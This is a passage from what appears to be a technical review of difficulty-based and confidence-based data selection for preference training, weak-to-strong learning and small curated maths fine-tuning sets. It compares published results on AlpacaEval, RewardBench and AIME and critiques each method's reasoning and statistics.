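The evidence against label noise as the main cause is weaker. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, high-quality dataset didn't restore performance. But if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong, so the test rules out only that most of the hard labels were errors. A better test on UltraFeedback used a reward model to find and reverse suspect labels. Win rates rose by less than one point, but that result depends on how well the reward model finds errors. Hard pairs also did more damage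 on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on the cleaner dataset.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They score pairs with a model that has already been through preference training and keep the 10% with the lowest signed gaps, because the gradient on a pair contains the factor σ(−gap), which shrinks as the gap grows. This is the argument behind GraNd, and it has the same weakness, because a large gradient can come from a wrong label. Qi, Xu and Jin restrict the argument to gaps of zero or more, where the factor is largest at zero, but their selection rule takes negative gaps first. If more than a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, the rule keeps only pairs that the scoring model ranks opposite to their labels.

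The table gives results for the three rules. All three papers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The win rates, in percent, correct for the judge's preference for long answers. The papers differ in their starting models and judging procedures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

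| Pairs kept | Share kept | Selected pairs | Random pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest combined gaps (Deng and colleagues) | 10% | 19.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Lowest loss (Gao, Li and colleagues) | 50% | 24.9 | not tested | 18.2 |
| Lowest signed gaps (Qi and colleagues) | 10% | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |

Dropping low-gap pairs improved on training with the full dataset by two to seven points, while selecting them instead merely matched it. Qi and colleagues' rule did better on another dataset, Skywork, reaching 20.6% against 18.1% for all pairs and 19.6% for random pairs.

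Their results for training reward models are mixed. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the selected tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets but beat the full data on only one. On Skywork's reasoning questions, the selected tenth scored 61.4%, against 63.4% for random pairs and 83.5% for all pairs. They write that their method beats training on the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward-model table it does so in only 11 of 20. Part of the gain may come from length, because the selected answers are longer than average. On Skywork, choosing the longest tenth gave over a quarter of the method's improvement over random selection.

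Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, but they kept only 10% of the pairs for it. They describe Selective DPO as selecting by "policy margin" and reward-model uncertainty, which isn't the procedure Gao, Li and colleagues set out.

### Two gaps that measure different things

Some of the disagreement comes from using "gap" for two different measures. A gap from a reward model indicates how likely the label is to be right, whereas a gap from the language model about to be trained indicates how much that model has left to learn from the pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by subtracting the size of the language model's gap from the size of the reward model's gap. The resulting score favours pairs that the reward model separates clearly and the language model doesn't.

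The score uses the absolute values of the two gaps because signed gaps can make a mislabelled pair look very valuable. In one example, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. With signed gaps, the pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average signed score. With absolute values, it scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3 for that version. However, absolute values also rank a pair low when the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, which is where training could help most.

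Huang and colleagues trained two models on a selected 40% of the pairs, and the models scored 2.5 and 6.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than with a random 40%. Selecting by large reward-model gaps or by small language-model gaps also beat random selection, but by less. They also prove that training on the pairs where the model is furthest from the true rewards takes fewer than half as many steps as random sampling. The proof assumes the true rewards are known, so it doesn't cover wrong labels.

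In Deng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, large implicit gaps usually helped. Their implicit gap comes from a model already trained on some of the preference data, so it is more like a second opinion on the label.

### Filtering a weaker model's labels

Confidence filtering helped little in early work on weak-to-strong training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the strong model trained on only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70–80%, even though the weak model was usually well calibrated. This is probably because better labels leave fewer errors to remove, while the filter still discards at least 80% of the data.

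Later work was more favourable to filtering. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports better student models after dropping the most uncertain labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) keeps the questions that the weak model answers consistently, trains the strong model on them, and has the strong model answer the discarded questions. A second filter removes the strong model's uncertain answers. Like BRC for boundary images, this method is meant to recover hard examples by giving them better labels.

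The most direct comparison is in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026). They trained a small network that uses a teacher model's internal activations at the last word of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to other questions of the same format. For example, a network trained on one multiple-choice benchmark selected labels for five others. Students in every condition trained on the same number of examples.

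The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over students trained on randomly selected teacher labels. The true-label results use a set of the same size.

| Task | Teacher–student pairs | Teacher's confidence | Learned predictor | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 8 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Competition maths | 4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Chess puzzles | 8 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

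Confidence filtering had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions and maths, but helped noticeably on chess. Showing the teacher five worked examples before measuring its confidence raised the gain on multiple-choice questions from 0.1 to 1.5 points. Selecting examples by the teacher's stated confidence was slightly worse on average than selecting at random, for both maths and chess. A better confidence score therefore helps a great deal, but the learned predictor needs labelled data and got worse when the task format changed.

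The predictor favoured easy chess puzzles, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked whether this explained its success. They drew a random sample of teacher labels with the same mix of difficulty as the predictor's selection. For the smallest of four students, this sample gave 24.8% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for the predictor and 22.1% for an ordinary random sample. For the largest, it gave 35.9%, compared with 44.1% for the predictor and 38.1% for the ordinary random sample. Easy examples therefore explain most of the gain for the smallest student, about a third of it for the second smallest and none of it for the two largest.

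Some of the teacher's apparent errors were good moves. About 5% of the selected moves differed from the official answer, and replacing them with the official answers made the students slightly worse.

They also offer a way to choose a cutoff without knowing the noise rate. It requires a small labelled sample from the target data. If n sample examples pass a cutoff and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share of wrong labels above that cutoff is at most

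r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 5.5 points, so the measured share must be below 4.5% to guarantee that at most 10% of labels are wrong. In their test with a 10% limit, the loosest cutoff that passed kept 16.1% of the data, and the actual noise rate in that data stayed under the limit. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to one cutoff fixed in advance, so searching over many cutoffs weakens it.

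### Maths solutions and the AIME scores

LIMO and s1, two projects from 2025, fine-tuned language models on small sets of difficult problems with carefully chosen solutions, most of them written by a stronger model. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published scores for models trained this way and tested on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. All the scores are for Qwen2.5-32B, and those for the hardest problems are averages over eight attempts.

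| Training examples | AIME 2024, all problems | Hardest AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% | |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million | | 64.9% |

The 1,000 examples in the middle column were curated from the 59,000, and they did better than the full set. On the hardest problems, the largest dataset did best. Dohmatob and colleagues use their theorems to explain both results, treating the base model as a good labeller for most AIME problems, where a few hard examples work better, and as a poor one for the hardest problems, where more data helps.

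They fitted this explanation to results that already existed, so the scores aren't a successful prediction. The theorems also match the results only loosely. In the theorems the labeller produces the training labels, but here a stronger model wrote most of the solutions and the base model only learned from them. The datasets behind the right-hand column come from different sources, which may be why 10,000 examples beat 114,000, and its 1,000 examples aren't the curated ones. The scores also don't include a comparison of easy and hard selections of the same size, which the theorems are about.

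The gap between 56.7% and 53.3% is small too. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the model trained on the curated set solved 17 and the model trained on the full set solved 16.
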